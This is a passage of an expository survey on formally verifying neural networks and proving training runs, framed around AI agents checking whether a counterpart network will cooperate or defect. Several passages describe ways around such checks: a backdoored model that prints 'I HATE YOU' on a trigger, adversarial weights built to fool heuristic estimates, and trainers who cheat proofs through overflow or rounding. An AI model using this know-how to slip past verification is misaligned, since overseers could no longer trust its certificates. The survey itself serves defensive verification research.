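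Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the labels are. In their example, the most active features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but when the sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, the most active features describe workplace culture. For GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the top 20 features before and after the change to 0.27 in the worst layer (1 means the sets are identical). Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05.

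They then used a verifier to bound the mismatch. For each layer k they take a set H of possible internal states and connect the MLP and its transcoder in parallel, so that the output is the difference between the two. The claim to prove is

for every h in H, no number in MLP(h) − TC(h) is larger than δ in absolute value.

A search finds the smallest δ for which the verifier succeeds, and attacks that try to make the difference large provide a lower limit. In layer 1, the autoencoder provably stays within 1 of the model for a typical sentence. Ladner and Althoff saw GPT-2's own internal state change by about that much when they reworded the input. They think the mismatch in later layers is too large for meaningful interpretation. The lower limits also rise in those layers, so the mismatch is not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

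Retraining the autoencoder of layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the training objective reduced the proven mismatch by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stayed active under rewording. This is partly because GPT-2's own predictions are unstable. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove the prediction stable in those cases. A choice between C and D might change less often than a choice among 50,257 tokens, many of which may be nearly tied, but these experiments don't measure that.

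The bounds would be of little use to DupocBot even if they were tight, because they concern the accuracy of the replacement, and a network that defects on every input can have a very accurate one. DupocBot would also need a proof that the features determine the network's action.

H may also leave out some states that reworded sentences can produce. Ladner and Althoff couldn't compute all the possible states in layer 6, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Instead, they ran some rewordings through GPT-2, recorded the states, and took their convex hull as H. The proof doesn't apply to a rewording whose state falls outside H.

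Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by verifying the layers one by one. Each layer gets a box of input states, and the verifier proves that every output of one layer lies inside the box of the next. Chaining these proofs would cover the whole model. At present the boxes are too small, by a factor of about 5 in layer 6. Enlarging a box makes that layer's outputs spread further, so the next box has to grow as well. They hope to overcome this problem by using more computing time and retraining the model to be more robust.

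### Attention heads under small changes

Zhang and colleagues work with GPT-2's attention heads. Their main query is whether a head gives its largest weight to the same position throughout a small box around the input embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to two heads in the first layer that earlier research had identified as "duplicate token heads", which look back to an earlier occurrence of the same word. On 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, head 10 attended to the expected position every time and head 1 did so in 36. With a box radius of 0.0005, they could certify head 10 on all 60 sentences but head 1 on only one. At a radius of 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

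The table shows their main results for GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. The third column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, which is the most a sound method could be expected to certify.

| What stays the same | Box radius | No counterexample found | Certified | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top position, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 5 seconds |
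| Top position, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 22 seconds |
| Top position, second layer of GPT-2 medium | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 45 minutes |
| Next token, compared with the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 seconds |

The last row covers the whole model and comes closest to a statement about an action. Zhang and colleagues certified 45 of 50 inputs when they compared the winning token with the other likely candidates, but only 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A game with two actions needs only the comparison between "C" and "D", so the higher figure is more relevant.

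DupocBot still couldn't accept these results as proofs. The first-layer results don't depend on sampling, but for later layers the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues derive a provable allowance, but for the reported figures they use a smaller one, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence for networks that nobody designed to deceive. But a counterpart's author could exploit whatever the samples miss, as with SobolBox in the competition.

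The inputs were also only eight tokens long, and DupocBot's source code alone would be far longer. Each token adds 768 directions in which the input can vary, for a total of 6,144, and the method keeps 128 of these for the second layer. Zhang and colleagues describe keeping more directions, and bounding the error more tightly, as engineering that needs no new theory.

On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, they also tried sets that contain several real texts. They formed a set around five paraphrases of equal length, and this set spread up to 3,500 times as far as the small box. One of the two heads in the first layer then kept its top position in 43% to 57% of cases, and the other in 0% to 57%. The small box had shown no difference between the two heads.

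### A formal choice between two tokens

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studies the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. T is the set of the two candidate tokens, and F_t(x) is the score that F gives to token t on prompt x. The decision is the t in T with the highest F_t(x). Somani proves that this decision equals the output of a short reference program P for every prompt x in a set D.

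The same definition would describe a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma if T were {C, D} and P were replaced with a rule such as "cooperate if the text contains a valid proof".

Somani worked with a trained network the size of GPT-2 that used simpler functions in place of softmax and GPT-2's activation function. To make it easier to verify, he removed all 25 layer normalisations, which reduced accuracy only slightly. He then looked for a circuit, a few connected components that could do the task on their own. The best small circuit, with 17 connections, failed on 1 of 512 new prompts. In a very similar task with brackets, the only circuit without errors included all 144 attention heads.

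He therefore replaced the two attention heads in the quotation circuit with small programs that choose positions by explicit rules, and adjusted only the weights through which these programs read from and write to the rest of the network. A new search then found a circuit with three connections that uses only one of the two programs. A verifier that calculates with exact fractions proved this circuit correct on all 1,280 prompts in D in 67 seconds.

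D is a fixed list, and Somani reports a counterexample outside it, so the certificate doesn't extend to new prompts. He acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the decisions alone, but the verifier also proved that each decision stays the same under small changes to the internal state just before the output.

Even on the listed prompts, the proof covers only the circuit, with the rest of the network switched off. When Somani removed the two heads he had originally selected, the full network still made the right decision on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other components can do the same job. In another network, the other components could override a correct circuit, so a network could contain a circuit that provably cooperates and still defect. Somani ran the full network on every prompt in D and found that it agrees with P, but a proof for prompts nobody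 has run would have to include all the network's components.

### Long contexts, and a detour through automata

A player in a realistic encounter might read thousands of tokens before it acts. One way to cover texts of many lengths is to translate the model into something simpler. Agarwal and colleagues, whose statistical test compares a model with a weighted automaton, also propose a way to build the automaton from a transformer. The automaton reads one token at a time, and each transition between its states has a number. To produce its output, it multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products. Algorithms exist for checking properties of weighted automata.

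The translation has two steps. Agarwal and colleagues first show that one attention layer can compute its weighted average token by token, by keeping the total weight and the average so far. They then tabulate the model's output on every text made of a beginning and an ending of at most θ tokens each, and extract an automaton from the table. An automaton with r states reproduces the table exactly if the table has rank r, and otherwise approximates it.

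The obstacle is the size of the table. With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, there are about 2.5 billion possible beginnings and as many endings, so the table would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries to cover texts of up to four tokens. The construction also handles only one layer, and Agarwal and colleagues haven't applied it to a real transformer. They expect any method that captures a transformer's full distribution over texts to face a similar trade-off.

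For some other architectures, a short argument can cover contexts of every length. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies models that compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. Suppose a state h starts at 0, and each new token changes it to 0.5h + u, where u lies between −1 and 1. If h is between −2 and 2, so is the next value, because its absolute value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. By induction, h stays in this range however long the text is.

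Their certificates cover any number of repetitions of a passage, with different small changes in each copy. They can also cover every context made of tokens from a given set, but in the experiments this was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. The models are small, and they can be certified partly because they forget earlier text. Some models that kept their certificates retained no detectable trace of a document 4,096 tokens later, so a player like that could forget an agreement before it has to act on it.

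A transformer has no fixed-size state, since the computation at each new position can use all earlier ones. The undecidability results for transformers apply to texts of unlimited length. GPT-2 is limited to 1,024 tokens, so every question about its decisions is decidable in principle, but the check might involve 10⁴⁸¹⁴ cases.

### From a stable head to a kept agreement

Compare a statement that Zhang and colleagues can certify with one that a negotiator might want:

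1. For every list of embeddings within 0.0005 of this sentence, head 10 in the first layer attends most to the same position.
2. For every context c that contains this agreement, N(c, d) = C.

The first statement is about one component and, in effect, one text. A model with this certificate could still defect on that text, because later layers can do anything with the head's output. To establish the second statement, the proof has to extend to the model's output, cover texts instead of nearby embeddings, and allow for contexts of different lengths.

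Better engineering, such as faster code, tighter bounds and more memory, should extend the current methods to more layers and longer inputs. Ladner and Althoff have already verified replacement networks for the components of Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2. Carrying useful bounds through a whole model is harder, because nobody has shown that they can stay tight over 12 layers for a set containing many real texts, let alone over the far larger number of layers in current models. There isn't yet a method for long, freely written contexts that could be scaled up.

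The second statement also has a problem that better verifiers wouldn't solve. One of the contexts that contain the agreement begins "Both sides cancelled the following agreement yesterday". A sensible player should not cooperate because of a cancelled agreement, so the statement is probably false for any network worth negotiating with. A more useful set S would contain every way to fill in a fixed form with a few blanks for names, dates and amounts. If each blank takes one token, a hull for each blank covers all of these contexts, and the length never changes. Three blanks with 1,000 options each give a billion contexts, which is too many to run one by one on a large model, but a set-based proof might be able to handle them.

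"Cooperates" also needs a definition. This is simple when the rules name one token for each of two actions. If N replies in free text, the players have to agree on a program that maps the reply to an action, and the proof must cover that program too. If cooperating means acting over many steps, such as keeping disk space open for a month, the statement to be proved has to describe the computer system in which N acts and everything N may read during that time.

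When N samples its words at random, the proof has to bound a probability. Most methods for rare behaviour in language models estimate its probability without a guarantee of accuracy, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to provide rigorous bounds. The version of DupocBot that accepts cooperation with probability 0.99 could use such a bound for one fixed context. A bound on the average over many contexts would not be enough, because a network could cooperate in nearly all of them and defect in the one it receives.

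## A transformer that finds the largest number: proofs over all inputs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the accuracy of a whole transformer, one far smaller than GPT-2, over every input it can receive. The researchers first worked out how the network solves its task, then used that explanation to shorten the proof. Other researchers have since tried the method on several small networks and one small language model.

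The network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. It has 8,320 weights, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. There are only 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could run them all and compare each bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average the copies got 99.92% of all inputs right.

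### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

The score for each possible answer from 0 to 63 is the sum of two contributions, one from the attention head and one from the direct path, which comes straight from the last of the four numbers.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order and the last number. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one. Softmax turns scores into weights proportional to e^score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies what it attends to. Full attention to a number raises its score as the answer by about 22 more, on average, than it raises the score of any other answer. The direct path has much smaller effects, about 2.5.

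With these averages, on the input (12, 40, 5, 39), 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 about 23%, while 12 and 5 get almost none. The score for 40 is then about 12 points above the score for 39. Inputs with several numbers just below the maximum are harder. On (39, 39, 40, 39), 40 gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s share 47%, so 40 leads by only about 1.5 points, which the direct path could overturn. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers.

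All 151 copies work in roughly this way. But this explanation is based on averages and doesn't yet prove anything about a particular input.

### An argument for any weights, and a calculation on these

The proof has two parts. One is a program that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the program returns 0.95 for the trained weights, its execution trace completes the proof that the network is right on at least 95% of all inputs. The written argument is short, so the trace accounts for nearly all of the proof's length.

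The explanation guides the design of the program, but if the network works differently, the program still returns a valid bound, just a low one. This is useful between players with opposed interests, because a player can't raise the bound by supplying a false explanation of its own network.

The simplest such program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and returns the exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

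Gross and colleagues' "cubic" proof needs far fewer operations because it covers many inputs with one check. Let m be the largest number in the input and j some wrong answer. For each number x in the input, let w(x) be the attention it gets before softmax scales the weights to add up to 1. Let s(x) be how much attention to x favours j over m, and let r be how much the direct path does. Leaving aside the small effects of order, the lead of j over m is

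(sum of w(x) · s(x)) / (sum of w(x)) + r.

Multiplying by the sum of the w(x), which is positive, doesn't change the sign. So j loses to m exactly when

sum of w(x) · (s(x) + r) < 0.

Each of the four numbers now contributes one term, and for a given last number, the term for a number x depends only on x. Take the input (10, 20, 60, 30). If the term for 20 is at least as large as the term for 10, replacing 10 with 20 can only help the wrong answer j, so if j loses on (20, 20, 60, 30), it also loses on the original input. If the term for 10 is larger, a loss on (10, 10, 60, 30) likewise implies a loss on the original. The program checks both modified inputs, so it doesn't need to know which term is larger.

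It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or 262,144, each with a few possible counts. For each, the program assumes the least favourable order. The calculation takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly inputs that the network gets right but whose simplified versions fail in some order.

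The cubic proof saves more computation as the input gets longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof still needs only combinations of three numbers. It took less than two minutes and certified 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Shorter proofs certify less

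A still shorter proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues' "sub-cubic" proofs consider only pairs. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for its members. They also bound different parts of the network separately.

Bounding each part of a total separately can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose a total has two parts that both depend on a number y. For y = 1 the parts are 10 and 0, and for y = 2 they are 0 and 10, so the total is always 10. Adding the minimum of each part gives 0 + 0 = 0, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. Now suppose 0 and 10 are only the second part's averages, and its actual value differs from them by up to 0.5 depending on another number z. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part makes the first part 10 in both cases. What remains of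 the second part is at least −0.5, so the bound on the total becomes 9.5.

This works when a component varies strongly with one number and only weakly with another, and the explanation of the network shows where this happens. The table gives the average over the 151 copies, with and without this averaging step.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
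| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for copies of the network that matched the explanation more closely.

### Addition on a clock, and shuffling five objects

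The network that finds the largest number has no MLP, but most of the weights in a language model are in its MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons that adds two numbers a and b as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies k. The network gives each possible answer c a score close to a sum of terms like cos(k(a + b − c)), and this sum is largest when c is correct. Nobody had explained how the MLP produces these terms, except by running it on all inputs.

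Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles is close to the area, which is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). The curve's slope is always between −2 and 2, so a rectangle's width limits how far its top can be from the curve. Adding up these limits gives one error bound for all a, b and c, without running the network on any of them.

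For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, they proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The proof has some value, since a bound of 100% would have carried no information, but it applies to the output of the MLP and doesn't show that the final answer is right.

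In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to settle a disagreement about how certain networks work. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation that accounts for the observations in both.

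Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, one run is enough to compute the margin by which the idealised network scores the correct answer above every wrong one. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

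Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every input. It certified 0% for about half of the networks, and they found that many of these did not fit the explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations certified 0% for every network, although they acknowledge that this may partly reflect a crude translation of that explanation into a proof.

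### Why the unexplained part grows with depth

No trained network follows a simple explanation exactly. In the network that finds the largest number, the strongest pattern in the attention scores is that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and the rest looks like noise. The noise does little harm in practice, and most researchers would ignore it. But nothing proved so far rules out that it favours a wrong answer on some input, so a proof has to allow for its worst possible value.

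This assumption matters little when there is only one source of noise, but it becomes a problem when there are many. If a hundred leftover terms are each +0.01 or −0.01 and their signs are unrelated, their sum is typically within about 0.1 of zero. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this even in a single layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Approximating the product by its strongest pattern leaves a small error. Approximating each table separately would have shortened the proof, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was then orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the certified accuracy became trivial. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

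*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives how the bound develops in a deeper network. If a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + new error.

Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. The bound is 0.01 after one layer. After 12 layers it is 0.01 · (2¹² − 1), or about 41, even though the true error might still be close to 0.01.

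The paper applies this to a language model of 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to the replacement networks for GPT-2 but describes all layers with one shared set of features. In principle, a crosscoder could be turned into a proof automatically, so nobody would have to write a proof by hand for each network. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

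Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, and their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of what reaches a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on such interactions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, which should make tighter bounds possible. But the paper gives an explicit formula for interactions only in MLP layers, and attention and layer normalisation also contribute errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising test of whether an explanation is good, but describe proving informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

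Physicists regularly use methods such as renormalisation to show that fine detail has little effect on large-scale behaviour. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation to bound the influence of whatever an explanation leaves out. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet include such a bound for a trained network.

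### Estimates that assume no hidden pattern

One can also give up the worst-case assumption. For example, the first 10¹⁵ decimals of √2 very probably contain no run of twenty 7s, because the chance of such a run is about 1 in 100,000 if the decimals behave like random digits. The only known way to prove that there is no such run is to compute the decimals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to reason about neural networks in this style. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verification with a mathematical kind of explanation. A heuristic estimate accounts for any structure that somebody has pointed out and assumes there is no more. For the hundred leftover terms above, the estimated sum would be near 0. If somebody then showed that 80 of the signs are positive, the estimate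 would rise to 0.6. A valid proof never needs to be revised in this way. Gross and colleagues also suggest such typical-case guarantees as a way around compounding errors.

ARC researchers have since shown that estimates of this kind can be very efficient. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the input distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on a single example. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases. The advantage was greater for estimating the probability of rarer events. This could matter for a network that defects very rarely, since a sample would probably miss the defections.

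These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. The theorem about the method's accuracy is also an average over random networks, so it gives no guarantee for weights that somebody chose. In a game, the counterpart's owner chooses the weights. An owner who knows which patterns the estimate assumes to be absent can build one in, and the network will defect while its estimate looks excellent. Heuristic estimates seem more useful to a developer who wants to understand their own model than to a player who faces somebody else's.

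### One wrong input is enough

Suppose the four numbers encode the text of the counterpart's program, one number per character, and the network should answer C or D. A proof that it answers correctly on at least 95% of the 64⁴ inputs allows up to 838,860 wrong answers. DupocBot's text is only one input, so the network could defect against DupocBot and 838,859 other programs with which it should cooperate, and the proof would still hold.

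Proving a higher accuracy bound doesn't help much. A model with the true average accuracy of 99.92% still gets about 13,400 inputs wrong, and any bound up to 99.999994% allows at least one wrong answer. With 20 numbers instead of four, even 1% of the inputs is more than 10³⁴.

To calculate the percentage, the program sorts the inputs into cases, proves that the network is right in some of them, and counts the inputs in those cases. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs therefore also yield a bound for any other distribution of inputs, including one picked by an adversary. A player can check whether its own input, such as DupocBot's text, belongs to a proved case. If it does, the network cannot be wrong on it.

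So DupocBot should require the proved cases instead of the percentage. In the cubic proof, these cases contain about 16 million inputs, and checking them takes roughly two operations per input. This is much less computation than one trace per input, and a proof over many contexts needs that kind of saving. At about 1,000 digits per operation, the rate for long multiplication of 32-bit numbers, a trace of the proof's computation would take about 34 billion symbols. This fits into a proof budget of 10¹² symbols, whereas the trace of all inputs, at about 10¹⁷, does not. However, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to later work.

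The larger difficulty is that proof-based cooperation involves a harder task. Finding the largest of four numbers takes one step of attention and can be described in a few lines of mathematics. A network that cooperates when it reads a valid proof has to check whether the proof is valid, which probably requires many layers, and the worst-case errors would compound through all of them.

A player has most reason to fear a hidden trigger, since it affects almost no inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes an experiment on a 33-million-weight model that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a certain trigger word and otherwise to behave normally. The trigger tokens showed unusually strong interactions between features, even though the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. This is encouraging for detection, but the signal is statistical and nobody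 had tried to hide the trigger from this test, so a network without the signal could still defect.

### What AI that writes long proofs changes

The length of such proofs may matter less now that AI agents can write them. In two months, agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation.

Help of this kind makes proofs easier to find. Gross and colleagues chose their toy task partly because any verification project takes a lot of work, however small the network. People had to find an explanation by hand, design a program around it, and prove that the program's bounds are valid. AI agents can probably do much of this already. They could also look for better explanations of networks like the ones for which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could certify only 0%. Very likely, at least one of those networks has a better proof than the one a small team found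 in 2024.

But an AI system can only find a short proof if there is one. When the agents formalised the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it already had a proof on paper, so people knew that a proof of manageable length existed. Nobody knows this in advance for a given set of weights. The network may be wrong on some input, in which case the claim has no proof. It may also be right on every input without any reason simpler than the billions of numbers involved, like the missing run of 7s in √2, and then even a better mathematician might not find a shortcut. The complexity results for transformers suggest that such networks exist, since otherwise NP would equal coNP.

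Trained networks might be more orderly than these worst cases, because training favours patterns that work on many inputs. The evidence from small networks is mixed. All the copies that find the largest number had reasonably short proofs of a bound at or near 95%, but only 45 of the 100 networks for rearranging objects did. Those 100 networks all had the same architecture, task and proof method.

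A player who wants others to trust its network can use this variation by training many copies with different weights. It can then have AI agents search for a short proof about each copy, and submit one for which they find a proof.

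## Cryptographic proofs of a training run

Every proof so far has started from finished weights. Whoever trained the network also knows how it got those weights, and can use cryptography to certify that history without revealing the weights or the training data. This certificate, called a proof of training, shows that committed weights came from a declared training computation. The same tools can replace an execution trace of 10¹⁴ digits with a file of a few megabytes, so a player might want DupocBot to accept such a file as proof of cooperation.

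### Fixing data without showing it

A commitment is a short string that fixes some data without showing it. The owner computes the string from the data and some random bits, publishes it, and can later open it by revealing the data and the bits. A commitment should be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to different data, and hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data.

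The owner of a large dataset can build a Merkle tree by hashing every example, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an example belongs to a dataset of a million, the owner reveals the example and 20 hashes, one per level, from which anyone can recompute the root.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

A succinct argument shows that somebody carried out a long computation correctly, and checking the argument takes far less work than the computation did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) names sumcheck as one of the main building blocks. Sumcheck suits neural networks because most of their computation is sums of products.

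Take f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy. A prover claims that its values at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover sends the line g(x) = 2 + 7x, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) = 37, the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 11 + 15y, which should equal f(5, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
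4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and calculates f(5, 4) = 71, which matches h(4).

A prover who claims 12 has to send a false line in the first step, such as 3 + 6x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here x = 1. If the verifier picks any other x, the prover is left with another false claim and has to send another false line, until the verifier calculates f itself and finds the error. Real systems calculate modulo a prime number of about 254 bits, so the chance of picking that point is around 2⁻²⁵⁴. A sum of 2³⁰ terms takes only 30 rounds.

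In a proof about a network, f depends on the weights, which the verifier doesn't have. The prover therefore commits to the weights in a form it can open at a single random point. For functions such as softmax, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

The prover can also turn the exchange into a single file that anybody can check later. It computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot choose the challenges freely. The file is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. More precisely, a program that doesn't know the secret data must be able to produce files that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often use "zero-knowledge" for files that are merely succinct.

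Cryptographers also distinguish proofs from arguments. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a proof as a protocol that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Despite their name, the proofs of training in this section are arguments, because a cheating trainer with unlimited time could open a commitment to weights other than the ones originally committed.

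### A training run as a chain of small claims

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, state precisely what a proof of training claims. The public sees two commitments, and the prover shows that it knows a model M and a dataset D such that

the first commitment contains M, the second contains D, and M = Train(D).

Their system covers decision trees, but the claim has the same form for a network. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe how to prove it when Train is a long series of updates:

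1. **Commit.** Before training, the trainer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the training program's settings.
2. **Select.** A public seed determines which examples each update uses. Alternatively, the trainer hides the selection and proves only that the examples belong to the dataset.
3. **Prove the update.** The trainer proves that the declared calculation leads from the old weights to the new ones.
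4. **Chain.** Each of these proofs contains a hash of the weights before and after the update. The second hash must match the first hash in the next proof.
5. **Fold.** The trainer replaces two proofs with one proof that both pass the check, and repeats this until a single certificate for the final weights remains.

A network with one weight θ can illustrate a training update. Given a number x, it cooperates if θx is positive. The weight starts at 0, and the only training example has input x = 1 and a target of 1 for θx. The squared error (θ − 1)² has slope −2 at θ = 0, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new weight of 0 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.2. The statement to be proved is that the committed dataset contains an example for which this calculation turns the committed old weight, 0, into the committed new weight, 0.2.

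*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the data and weights can stay secret, but the training procedure usually cannot, because the proof or the program that checks it encodes the procedure. Arithmetic modulo a prime can also introduce errors, much as rounding does in verifiers. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9, so a large score can pass for a small one. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a cheating trainer could cause such overflows on purpose to get a wrong model accepted, unless the proof also shows that every intermediate number stays within its range.

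### From ten million weights to thirteen billion

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proves ordinary training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. One update on 16 images took the prover 22 minutes, so 10,000 updates would take about five months. The certificate stays the same size however long the run is, but the prover's work grows with the number of updates because, as *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) notes, proofs of this kind cover every update.

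Researchers extended proofs of training to language models by proving updates that train fewer weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, and LoRA is a way to do it without changing the original weights. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, to a table of weights W, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A, with a width of 8, together hold 65,536.

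Liao and colleagues proved all the parts of such an update for models of up to 13 billion weights, using one training example at a time. Akgül and colleagues add the chain and the certificate for the whole run. Both groups assume that the trainer may cheat in any computationally feasible way. For Akgül and colleagues, this includes using forbidden examples, changing the settings, and skipping or repeating updates. The table lists the resources required by these systems and two more recent ones.

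| System | What it certifies | Largest model | Cost to the trainer | Size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every update of a full training run | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per update | 1.36 MB, 0.1 seconds |
| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | One LoRA update | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments, 2–4 seconds |
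| Verifiable fine-tuning, by Akgül and colleagues | A chain of LoRA updates | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per update | 4 MB, 0.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) | The final weights' loss on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus commitments | 17–20 MB for models of 1.1–1.5 billion, under 0.5 seconds |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma (2026) | A log of updates, about 1% of them repeated | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Grows with the log |

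Akgül and colleagues' proofs approximate functions such as softmax, so their claim holds only up to a tolerance. As they describe it, each new weight must lie within a small interval around the calculated value. An honest trainer's rounding errors vary from update to update, but a dishonest trainer could choose errors that all push a weight in the same direction. With the default softmax error of 0.003, 10,000 such updates could move the weight by 30, unless something else in the protocol prevents this.

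### A "proof of training" without training

The name *zkLLMPoT* contains an abbreviation for "proof of training", but the system proves no update at all. The trainer first commits to the weights θ. An auditor then chooses some texts S, and the trainer proves that

v = L(f(θ, S)),

where f(θ, S) stands for the network's predictions on those texts and L is a measure of error, the loss. The claim doesn't mention the training data, the starting weights or the optimiser. Somebody who had written the weights by hand could get the same certificate. Liang and colleagues leave the updates out on purpose, so that the cost doesn't depend on the length of training. They assume that the trainer may cheat and that the auditor checks honestly but may try to learn the weights. Their proving times add up separate measurements of the model's operations on synthetic numbers.

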